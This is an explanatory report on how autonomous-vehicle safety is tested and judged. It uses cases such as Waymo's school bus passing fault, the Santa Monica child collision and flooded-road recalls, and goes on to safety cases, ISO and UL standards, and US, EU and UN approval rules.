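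Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reported an 83% reduction in airbag crashes up to the end of 2024, almost the same as the latest figure. Updates to the cars since then have not noticeably worsened their overall record, although an update could have made them worse in some rare situation.

Critics can also object that the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo says that it wants to measure its effect on existing traffic, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare a fleet with either all drivers or only sober, attentive ones, but add that a crash rate below the human rate does not by itself make a fleet safe.

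### Crashes that the count leaves out

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 12 more, another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction. The software probably could not have prevented most of these crashes. When it did contribute, it was usually by driving too cautiously.

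In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not approved for freeways onto US 101 in San Francisco. It stopped in the right-hand lane, where there was no shoulder. Just over two minutes later, an SUV swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

This crash would not appear in Waymo's comparison with human drivers, which covers only crashes on surface streets in which something touches the Waymo. The contact rule is reasonable because police records also leave out vehicles that nobody hit. But a driverless car may be more likely than a person to stop in a dangerous place, and if other drivers then collide only with each other, the harm does not count towards its crash rate. Waymo responds to concerns about stopped cars by saying that its figures include every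 collision with one, but they still leave out these crashes between other vehicles.

### What an average can hide

Neither Waymo nor IIHS gives crash rates for darkness, for child pedestrians or for the hours when children travel to school. The main obstacle is that official mileage figures for human drivers are annual totals, which do not show when people drove. Teoh and colleagues found that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. This could mean that Waymo's cars do relatively badly at night or that they do more of their driving then.

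Jang's crash-type paper cites a study that matched crashes of automated and human-driven vehicles by conditions and found that crashes of automated vehicles were 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk. The study mixed driver assistance with automated driving, so the result may not apply to robotaxis, but it is still a reason to collect mileage by time of day.

Better mileage data would not solve the problem of small numbers. Waymo's seven pedestrian injuries probably include the child one of its cars struck in Santa Monica in January 2026. BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* reports that the child ran out past a double-parked SUV near a school and suffered minor injuries. This crash counts the same in the total as one involving an adult on an open street at noon.

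If 10% of the pedestrians injured by human drivers were children, 30% were hit in the dark, and the two were independent, only about 2.8 of the 93 pedestrian crashes expected from human drivers would involve a child in the dark. Even if Waymo had no such crashes, the result would just miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, because a fleet no safer than human drivers would have none about 6% of the time. If the crash also had to involve a parked van or rain, the expected number would fall to a fraction of one.

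Crash counts exclude failures that don't lead to a crash, such as a robotaxi illegally passing a stopped school bus when no child is crossing.

With the same assumed shares, a fleet twice as dangerous as human drivers to children in the dark would have five or six such crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. If it injured only one or two other pedestrians, its total would still be seven, and the company could correctly report 93% fewer pedestrian injuries even though its cars had a systematic fault that doubled the risk to children in the dark.

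## What investigations of real failures show about testing

Investigators who work out, step by step, what the software did in a particular case can find faults that don't show up in crash totals. In the United States, NHTSA looks for safety defects and can order a recall, while the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for causes and makes recommendations. Companies also explain failures when they file a software recall, a formal report to NHTSA of a safety defect that they correct by changing the software or limiting where and when the cars drive.

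### Why Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses

American drivers have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street and stopped. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), it then drove around the front of the bus, near students getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened already.

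Waymo explained the cause in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). An older software feature makes the car move on when it seems to be blocking a bus or other priority vehicle. In a release dated August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, Waymo changed how a separate part of the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After the change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a stopped school bus as blocking the bus, presumably because it predicted that the bus would pull away. The older feature then made the car drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

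Waymo's engineers found this in October, while investigating why its cars were passing school buses more often. They sent a correction to the fleet between November 5 and November 17. On November 24, NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo filed one on December 10, covering 3,067 vehicles. The fleet, which drove two million miles a week, covered about 18 million miles between mid-September and November 17. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

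Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called the September incident an "edge case" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Yet the company's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, says its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters every week (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

### A test that could have caught the fault before release

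Developers usually do regression testing, which means rerunning old tests on each new version of their software to check that a change has not broken something that used to work. Any sensible set of tests for an American robotaxi includes a stopped school bus, but the August release could have passed many such tests. The car often slowed or stopped correctly and drove on later, so a test that ended when the car stopped, or one that counted only collisions, would have recorded a success.

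To catch the fault, a simulation would have to keep a bus stopped with its lights flashing for perhaps a minute and fail the car if it moved before the stop arm folded in. Testers would also need to vary the car's position, because the fault depended on whether the car seemed to be in the way. They could place the car behind the bus, facing it, or on a side street as in Atlanta, and add a second priority vehicle waiting behind.

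Engineers could also have compared the two versions without knowing what to look for. They could have collected recordings in which the previous version waited correctly, run the new version on the same sensor data and listed every case in which it behaved differently. This works well for a school bus, because the bus stands still whatever the car does. In a week or two, Waymo's cars could probably record the 3,000 encounters needed to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000. However, most of the differences would be harmless, and people would have to sort through them to find the dangerous ones.

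Testing the prediction software alone would have been less useful. The new method may well have predicted other vehicles more accurately on average, and its mistakes about stopped buses became dangerous only when the older feature acted on them. The recall filing gives no details of the tests Waymo ran before the August release.

### The violations after the fix

The best record of what happened next comes from the Austin school district in Texas, which has cameras on all 519 of its buses. By November 20, the district had counted 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. It asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company had corrected the software, and Waymo declined. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that five of the violations came after November 5, when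 Waymo told the district that the updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence of whether the fix worked, because some cars did not receive it until November 17.

Later violations do not show whether the fix helped. The district reported a 20th citation by December 1, and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists four more violations, on December 11, 13 and 19 and January 12. The first 19 occurred over about 13 weeks, or about 1.5 a week. If schools were open for about five of the weeks between November 20 and January 12, that rate would have produced about seven more, and the district counted five. A difference that small could easily be chance, but the count is also too small to rule out a large improvement.

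In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and worked there for four hours. The district's transport director said Waymo's cars committed two or three more violations on the street afterwards. Waymo said it was collecting data on light patterns and conditions, so the session may not have been meant to test the whole car.

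The parking-lot session would have been too short even as a test. If each car met a bus every two minutes, the session would have included 240 encounters. A fault that appears in 1 of every 1,000 encounters has about a 79% chance of not appearing in 240. A parking lot also lacks the traffic and lane layouts that could lead the software to classify the car as blocking someone.

Waymo's explanation may also have been incomplete. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in Atlanta since May, so at least one probably happened before the August release. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* argues that the explanation does not match the videos, because many of the cars did not visibly stop or even slow down. The Austin transport director also says that some did not stop. Cars that never stopped for the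 bus cannot have failed by deciding to start again, so there was probably at least one other fault that the correction did not address.

Koopman thinks Waymo should have excluded stopped school buses from its operational design domain (ODD) until its cars could handle them. The cars could have avoided bus routes at certain hours, since school districts publish the times and places of their stops. Waymo would have lost service on those routes during some of its busiest hours, and a car could still have met a late bus. But the company already knew its cars were failing in this situation, and it had no evidence from the street that its fix worked.

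### The remote assistant who answered "No"

On January 12, 2026, a remote assistant's mistake led a Waymo in Austin to pass a stopped school bus illegally, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, the empty car stopped for the bus, which was on the opposite side of an undivided road. The car then sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past with the bus's stop arms still extended.

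The software had stopped the car in the right place and sent the assistant the right question. The encounter would have counted as a success in a simulation where the assistant always answers correctly. To test for assistants' mistakes, Waymo could show them recorded scenes with known answers, with the video quality and time pressure of real service. It could also feed wrong answers into the simulator and check whether the software detects that they conflict with the flashing lights still visible on the car's cameras.

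Rare mistakes by assistants add up. If cars asked for help in 1 of every 10 encounters with a stopped bus, and assistants gave the wrong answer 1% of the time, they would wrongly let a car drive on in 1 of every 1,000 encounters. A fleet that meets thousands of school buses a week could then commit several violations a week even if the driving software never made a mistake.

People were driving five of the six vehicles that passed the bus that morning, so the assistant's mistake was not unusual for that street. But a company that handles many encounters through a small group of assistants can measure and correct their mistakes in a way that a city cannot with its drivers.

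### The federal query into the remedy

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the correction had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency identified happened after Waymo said every car had the new software. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that the company also welcomed further discussion of how recall procedures should work for software that changes over time.

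The figures show that violations continued after the correction, but a recall query doesn't establish that the remedy failed. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before every car had the correction, while NHTSA's first investigation continued for almost a year afterwards. Even if the correction had halved the weekly rate of violations, about three-quarters of them would have come after it, ignoring school holidays and changes in fleet size. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), an anonymous blog post whose writer read the filing, says that NHTSA kept the total confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how much the rate changed.

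Waymo's statement about citations could be strong evidence of improvement if the company kept driving in Austin during school hours. Schools are open for about 20 weeks between the end of March and early November, so one violation a week there would have produced about 20 citations. But the statement is the company's own. Outside Austin, many violations may happen where no camera records them.

### The child in Santa Monica

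On January 23, 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo struck a 9-year-old girl near her elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), also preliminary, reports that the car was empty, had just dropped off a passenger outside the school, and was travelling at 17 mph. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet before where the car hit her.

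Investigators disagree about what hid the child from the car. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) says that she ran from behind a double-parked SUV. NTSB, which had video from the car and the school, says that she got out of the last of five vehicles queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane and ran between it and the SUV ahead.

In the usual version of the scenario, empty vehicles are parked along the kerb. Here, the vehicles were in a traffic lane, the child came from the Waymo's left, and an opening door may have given some warning. A set of tests that varied only the spacing and height of parked vehicles would have missed all of these differences.

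Waymo says its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo also says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB confirms the initial speed but gives no impact speed.

By the earlier formula for impact speed, a small difference in response time would produce this gap. If both drivers brake at 7 metres per second squared, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.6 metres and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.3 metres. The Waymo would therefore have begun braking about 2.3 metres sooner, a distance it covers in 0.30 seconds at 17 mph. At 8 metres per second squared, the difference is 0.26 seconds. An advantage of about 0.3 seconds is plausible for a computer, and it would have made the injury less severe.

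This comparison assumes that the model driver approaches at the same speed as the Waymo. NHTSA is separately asking whether the car showed appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, with children and a crossing guard nearby. The table shows why the answer matters. It assumes that the Waymo takes 0.5 seconds to respond, that the model driver takes 0.8 seconds, and that both brake at 7 metres per second squared. With these assumptions, Waymo's figures imply that the girl appeared about 7.4 metres ahead of the car.

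| Approach speed | Waymo | Model human |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | hits at 6 mph | hits at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | stops | hits at 9 mph |
| 13 mph | stops | stops |

At 15 mph, the Waymo would have stopped before reaching her. This holds for any response time, as long as she appeared at the same distance and the car braked equally hard. An attentive person driving at 13 mph would also have stopped, despite responding more slowly than the software.

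This doesn't prove that 17 mph was too fast. That depends on how a careful driver would approach a queue of cars outside a school, which a comparison that starts both drivers at 17 mph cannot show.

A test of caution would include the queue, the crossing guard and the other children, and record the car's speed. Testers could run it many times without a child running into the road, because it measures how the car drives when a child might run out.

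### Flood water that the car detected

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to drive through and slowed down, but still drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation systems and warns that driving into such water can cause a loss of control.

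The software detected the water but decided to continue, so a test of detection alone would have missed the problem. Unlike the school bus fault, this one apparently didn't come from a recent change, because the recall covers software dating back to March 2022. The cars had probably always been able to make this mistake but had rarely encountered deep water on a fast road.

A simulated test could tell the planning software that there is deep water ahead and fail it unless the car stops. Deciding how deep the water must be before the car should stop is harder, because a car that stops for every puddle on a 40 mph road risks being hit from behind, and the surface doesn't show how deep the water is. Testers would need to vary depth, speed and the traffic behind the car, and include shallow water where the car should keep going.

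Waymo narrowed the ODD the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads when flooding was likely. It had declined to keep them away from Austin's school buses. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter of May 11, notes that Waymo was still developing the final remedy.

Narrowing the ODD keeps the car away from a danger but doesn't make it better at handling it, so the restriction depends on accurate forecasts and maps. A weather forecast won't predict a flood from a burst water main, for example. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, which suggests that the first restrictions covered too little. Engineers could test such restrictions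 by counting how many floods in past weather records they would have kept the cars away from.

### Closed freeway lanes

In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles that could enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Waymo had paused its freeway rides in May and resumed them in July after making corrections.

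On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction zone on US 101 in California. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every city where it offered them, and that the construction zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

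The three cars in the same construction zone probably all made the same mistake, so their failures were not independent. The incident also shows the limits of testing a correction only on the cases that prompted it. A car may handle a copy of the May closure and still fail at one with cones arranged differently, so engineers need to keep some closures out of development and use them only for the final test.

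### Tesla's cameras in glare and fog

Failures of Tesla's FSD (Supervised) are useful for designing tests because the software did not detect that its cameras' view had become poor. They are little help in estimating how often a robotaxi would crash, because FSD (Supervised) is driver assistance. NHTSA began investigating in October 2024, after a Tesla using FSD killed a pedestrian. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, the agency moved the case to its highest level of investigation, covering about 3.2 million vehicles.

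Tesla's FSD system is supposed to detect glare, fog or dust that impairs its cameras and warn the driver to take over. In the nine crashes under review, it gave no warning or gave one only just before impact. In additional crashes revealed by Tesla's responses, NHTSA found that FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency suspects there were more crashes, because limits in Tesla's data prevented a uniform search for them.

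Tesla updated the warning system after the pedestrian's death. A later analysis found that the update would have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes. If the nine were a random sample, the true share of crashes the update would affect could be anywhere from about 7% to 70%. Replaying past crashes is an easy way to find out that a correction is inadequate, but nine crashes are far too few to measure how well it works.

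An ordinary detection test measures how many pedestrians the software finds in fog. Testers would also have to measure how often the software detects that its sensors can't see, and how many seconds of warning the driver gets. A warning half a second before impact would count as correct in a detector test, but it would be too late to help a driver who is looking elsewhere. An ADS also needs to detect when its sensors can't see, and because it has no driver to warn, it has to slow down or stop by itself.

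### The death in Tempe in 2018

On March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across an unlit part of a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded its record of her earlier movements each time, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It also delayed emergency braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms.

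The safety driver was looking at her phone, and investigators named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. But the software also contributed, through a fault in how it connected one moment with the next. A track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle across the road could have exposed that fault, but a test on separate pictures could not.

### Mechanisms and rates

A single failure can disprove a claim that a car always stops for school buses and reveal what went wrong. Engineers can then confirm the cause by experiment, for example by replaying an encounter from September 2025 with the older feature for priority vehicles switched off. If the car now waits, the feature was necessary for that failure. This needs no statistics because the question is about one encounter.

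Engineers who find one cause of a failure may not have found them all. In Austin, the same violation could come from the feature Waymo described, from a fault that kept some cars from slowing down at all, or from an assistant's wrong answer. Fixing one leaves the others in place, which would explain how Waymo's cars could keep passing buses even after the company fixed a real fault.

The cases also cannot show how often a failure happens, because people notice some failures more than others. Austin found many violations because it has cameras on every bus, but a city without cameras could have just as many and record none.

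Comparisons with human drivers have the same problem. In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), Peña claims that the November updates made the cars better than people at handling stopped school buses. Koopman concludes the opposite from the Austin figures, dividing Waymo's 24 violations by its roughly 200 cars there to get 12%, against about 1% for human drivers. But robotaxis drive much farther than private cars. Two million miles a week across 2,000 to 3,000 robotaxis is about 650 to 1,000 miles each, while a private car might cover 230. Adjusting for distance would reduce the difference from about twelvefold to three- or fourfold.

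The district's police also say that about 98% of the drivers it cited did not receive a second citation, while Waymo received 24. That comparison is partly unfair to Waymo, because its software drives about 200 cars and meets far more buses than any one person does. But a correction to the software should reach all 200 cars at once, so treating Waymo as one driver is fair in that respect. Neither comparison shows whether the cars are better or worse than people. Answering that would require Waymo to publish how many stopped school buses its cars encountered, as well as how many they passed.

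## Safety cases, standards and approval rules

No developer can finish testing a self-driving car, so any car that is released has gaps in its testing. The usual way to justify releasing it is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms were writing safety cases long before robotaxis existed.

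### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car stops for any child who comes into view 10 metres ahead". Evidence is a test result, a log or an analysis. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and is easy to leave out because the link often seems obvious.

Suppose a company wants its robotaxis to drive past schools at dusk. Its main claim is that they pose no unreasonable risk to children there, on dry or damp roads, at up to 15 mph. It could support this with five smaller claims, using figures invented for illustration:

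| Claim | Evidence | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The cars stay below 15 mph near schools at dusk | speed logs and a map of schools | the map may lack a new playground |
| 2. They detect any child in view 10 metres ahead | 300 track runs with child dummies, all successful | real children vary more than dummies |
| 3. They brake within half a second of detecting her | track runs and simulation | wet leaves may weaken the braking |
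| 4. If glare or dirt blocks the sensors, they notice and pull over | tests with covered lenses, recordings of low sun | a partly blocked sensor is harder to notice |
| 5. Situations that nobody tested add little risk | 20,000 passes with a safety driver, none needing a takeover | a rare danger may not have come up |

With the brakes assumed in earlier examples, a car that responds in half a second stops from 15 mph in about 6.6 metres. If the first three claims are true, the car will stop before it reaches a child who comes into view 10 metres ahead. The fourth claim covers evenings when the sensors can't see properly, and the fifth covers anything the company forgot.

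The company also has to state in its safety case what the car cannot do. If a child appeared 5 metres ahead of the car when it was travelling at 15 mph, the car would still be moving at about 10 mph when it hit the child. The company has to argue that this will happen rarely enough to be acceptable, or slow its cars further, for example to 10 mph, at which the car would stop in time.

### Where the argument is weakest

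The fifth claim has the weakest support. Suppose a child entered the road 20 times during the 20,000 passes and the car stopped every time. At 95% confidence, those 20 stops would rule out only failure rates above about 14%. The 300 track runs rule out rates above about 1%, but only for the dummies and conditions tested.

If the company releases 50 cars and each passes a school twice every evening, the cars will encounter about 36 children in the road in a year. They would fail to stop for about five of those children at a 14% failure rate, or about one every three years at a 1% failure rate. The company can use the lower figure only if a car that stops for dummies also stops for real children, and more runs with the same dummies would not show that.

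An assessor can challenge this step by listing reasons why it might be false, which safety engineers call defeaters. One is reflective clothing, which made the Honda Accord do worse at night. The company can respond by testing dummies with reflective school bags, and the assessor can look for another defeater. This process never proves that the list of defeaters is complete, but it makes the company look for evidence against its own claim.

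Without such challenges, a safety case can become paperwork for a decision people have already made. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. A British inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was already safe. A robotaxi company could similarly assume that its cars are safe because they have driven millions of miles without incident.

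### What the standards require for unknown hazards

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* explains how developers can meet ISO 21448's requirement on the residual risk from unknown hazards. They choose an acceptance criterion, the level of risk they will accept, then turn it into a validation target, such as a number of miles without a particular failure. To look for unknown hazards, the standard recommends exploring real roads and testing a fleet over a long period. After release, developers have to check whether their estimate of the residual risk was accurate.

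The search for hazards must also extend beyond the operational design domain (ODD). A company whose cars are supposed to park before dark still has to consider what happens if one is stuck outside a school after sunset. But the standard requires only "sufficient" coverage of the relevant scenarios, and according to the paper, engineers have no widely accepted answer to how much testing is enough.

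UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, makes the safety case its main requirement. Koopman led the drafting. The standard lists hazards and common mistakes, and developers must address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. It prescribes no particular road test or pass mark. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when a claim has stopped being true. For the second claim in the example, the company could record how far away its cars first detect each child. If the cars often don't detect children in plain view until they are 7 metres away, the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt. Developers can discover unknown hazards this way before they cause a crash.

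ISO 34502, published in 2022, sets out a process for evaluating safety with scenarios. It divides difficulties into those that affect perception, traffic and vehicle control, and concentrates on critical situations that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. This gives testers a fair standard for known hazards but offers less protection against unforeseen ones.

ISO 34505:2025 covers the next step, turning scenarios into test cases. According to BSI, each test case needs an objective, inputs, steps, a platform such as a simulator or track, and an expected result. The standard includes criteria for judging test cases by frequency, criticality and complexity, and for measuring how well they cover the system's requirements and the conditions in which it drives. Writing down the expected result could have helped to expose Waymo's school bus fault.

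### How safe is safe enough

ISO 21448 lets developers justify accepting a risk in several ways. They can reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, or show that the new system is at least as safe as a comparable existing one. They can also aim for a positive risk balance, in which the system prevents more harm than it causes, or require that the system add very little to the death rate of the age group least likely to die. All of these need a benchmark, and the choice of benchmark can determine whether a car passes.

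The simplest safety criterion for a self-driving car is that it causes less harm than the average human driver, which researchers can check with crash records. A stricter criterion compares the car with a careful human driver, although somebody has to define "careful". A third, "no unreasonable risk", considers how severe the harm is and how easily it could be prevented, but requires the most judgement. A fourth is that no group of road users should end up worse off.

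In the following invented example, the first two criteria disagree with the last:

| Serious injuries per 100 million miles | Average human | Careful human | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 60 | 35 | 20 |
| Adult pedestrians and cyclists | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Child pedestrians | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 80 | 46 | 32 |

The car causes 60% fewer serious injuries than average drivers and 30% fewer than careful ones, so it passes both tests. But it injures twice as many children as average drivers, so it fails the test for groups. For every 100 million miles, keeping it off the road until it improves would prevent two injuries to children but result in 50 more injuries to everyone else.

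The total number of injuries matters, but a lower total is a weak reason to leave the fault in place. The children didn't choose to take the extra risk, and many of the people who benefit are in vehicles. If most of the extra injuries happen near schools, the company can avoid those streets until it corrects the fault and still keep most of the benefit. Under the "no unreasonable risk" criterion, the ease of this precaution would be a strong reason to require it.

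The criterion for groups is the hardest to check. Crash records contain too few children to show whether a car meets it, so developers need to compare detection and braking for different groups before release. They also have to choose which groups to compare, because a car that is safer for children on average could still be more dangerous for children in wheelchairs.

### Who has to approve the car

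A company's safety case may persuade its own managers, but whether anybody else has to accept it depends on where the car will drive:

| Rules | Who clears the car for release | What the decision is based on | What can follow a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | the manufacturer | its own certification that the vehicle meets existing standards | a defect investigation and recall |
| California | state agencies | permits for successive stages of testing and use | limits on a permit, or its suspension |
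| EU | a national approval authority | tests and the manufacturer's documents | withdrawal of the approval |
| UN regulation, not yet in force | a national approval authority | audits, tests and a safety case | reports to the authority, which can act on the approval |

The United States has no federal standard for how an ADS must drive. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, explains that federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective. That requirement suits a fixed test, such as those in the automatic braking rule, much better than a safety case, whose contents vary by company. Self-certification lets companies release improvements quickly, but regulators may learn of a hazard only after it has endangered somebody, as happened with the school buses.

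NHTSA is updating its guidance on automated driving systems, which is voluntary and would remain so. According to a GlobalAutoRegs summary of the agency's plans, possible chapters include safety cases, remote assistance and testing methods. NHTSA began taking comments on July 31, 2026, and plans to accept them for a year.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and public deployment, and the state's Public Utilities Commission issues permits for passenger service. The state can therefore act without waiting for a recall. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and it banned Waymo from freeways within a week of the November construction zone incidents. Both actions followed failures on the road, so a permit doesn't show that the state has found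 every hazard in advance.

In the European Union, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. Regulation 2022/1426 covers the ADS of fully automated vehicles, including shuttles and robotaxis operating in a defined area. According to the regulation, automated driving is too complex to assess with performance requirements and tests alone, so manufacturers also have to document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios and throughout its lifetime.

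An annex to the regulation gives an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 mph, that is one death per 250 million miles, a bit over a third of the American rate in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that it meets this target, a fleet would need to drive about 30 million hours without a death, which would take 100 cars driving day and night about 34 years. A manufacturer that adopts the target therefore has to rely mainly on other evidence to argue that its cars meet it.

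### The UN regulation on automated driving

On June 24, 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries voted on identical rules under two treaties with different legal effects.

The rules will become UN Regulation No. 185 under a 1958 treaty with 62 parties, including EU countries, Japan and Britain. A United Nations (2026) notice dated July 30 gave the parties six months to object. If more than a fifth of them (at least 13) object, the regulation fails. Otherwise, it will count as adopted and enter into force around January 30, 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) incorrectly reported that the rules would enter into force in about a month. As of late 2026, no authority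 can approve a car under the regulation.

The United States, China and Canada belong instead to a 1998 treaty, under which the same rules became Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which has no direct force in any country. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member is expected to begin its own process for adopting the rules and to give written reasons if it decides it cannot. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy them into its own regulations.

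The rules say that an ADS must be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They contain some absolute wording too, including "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". No finite set of tests could prove that, and Sidley notes that the draft contained no numerical performance limits. Most of the practical burden therefore falls on the evidence a manufacturer has to provide:

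- For scenarios, Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that regulators audit the manufacturer's analysis to check that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. The manufacturer is expected to use simulation, track tests and real roads, and has to show that its simulations are credible.
- Auditors examine the company's safety management system, meaning how it assigns responsibility, handles hazards and controls changes, from development until the cars leave service.
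- After release, the manufacturer has to monitor its cars, investigate safety problems and report significant ones to the authorities. The cars must also record safety data that investigators can retrieve.

In a March session report published as GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group said that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Regulators can therefore question a gap in the safety case that a fixed test would not cover. But two authorities could judge the same safety case differently. Under the 1958 treaty, a manufacturer whose car is approved in one country can sell it in the others without further checks, so a lenient authority could affect road safety beyond its own borders.

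Regulators are already working on gaps in the text. A British paper from September found requirements with no matching assessment and assessments with no matching requirement. Another proposed considering rules for what the car should do when remote support fails to arrive. Japan asked for work on systems that use end-to-end learning, because it can be hard to reproduce their decisions or find the cause of a crash.

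China plans to combine a safety case with more standardised testing. Beijing Daily's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026) reported in June that a mandatory national standard was awaiting approval. The standard covers the core of the UN rules and adds uniform test scenarios. These would make it easier to compare manufacturers, but manufacturers could also tune their cars to the scenarios.

### Controls that stand in for missing tests

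A developer that has not tested its cars near schools at dusk can exclude those streets from the ODD at that time. It then has to show that its maps and sunset times keep the cars off those streets, which is easier than showing that the cars are safe around children but still requires evidence. Waymo's flooded-road recall and the service pauses that followed show how a restriction can cover too little. The car also needs a safe way out if an unexpected road closure sends it past a school.

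Staged release limits how many people a hidden fault can harm before somebody notices it. After 20,000 passes without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 20,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, another 20,000 passes would include about three failures. To keep the expected number at 0.3 or below, the company could add only 2,000 passes before reviewing the results. Fifty cars would complete these in 20 days. If each later stage also added 10% to the total number of passes, the total would double after eight stages.

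This is slow, and a company with strong evidence from other tests could reasonably go faster. But the calculation shows why a successful trial with 50 cars is weak support for expanding immediately to 5,000. Stages also help only if the company sets stopping conditions in advance and doesn't quietly add snow or faster roads at the next stage.

Every software update can invalidate part of the safety case. Developers need to work out which claims the update affects, rerun the relevant tests and keep a way to restore the previous version. Requiring regulators to approve every update could delay urgent corrections. A paper that the Netherlands submitted in October proposes auditing how a company manages its AI, including its data, tests and model changes, so that each updated model would not need a new approval. This would be practical for frequent releases, but the school bus fault in Waymo's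 August 2025 release is a good reason for auditors to examine the updates themselves as well as the written process.

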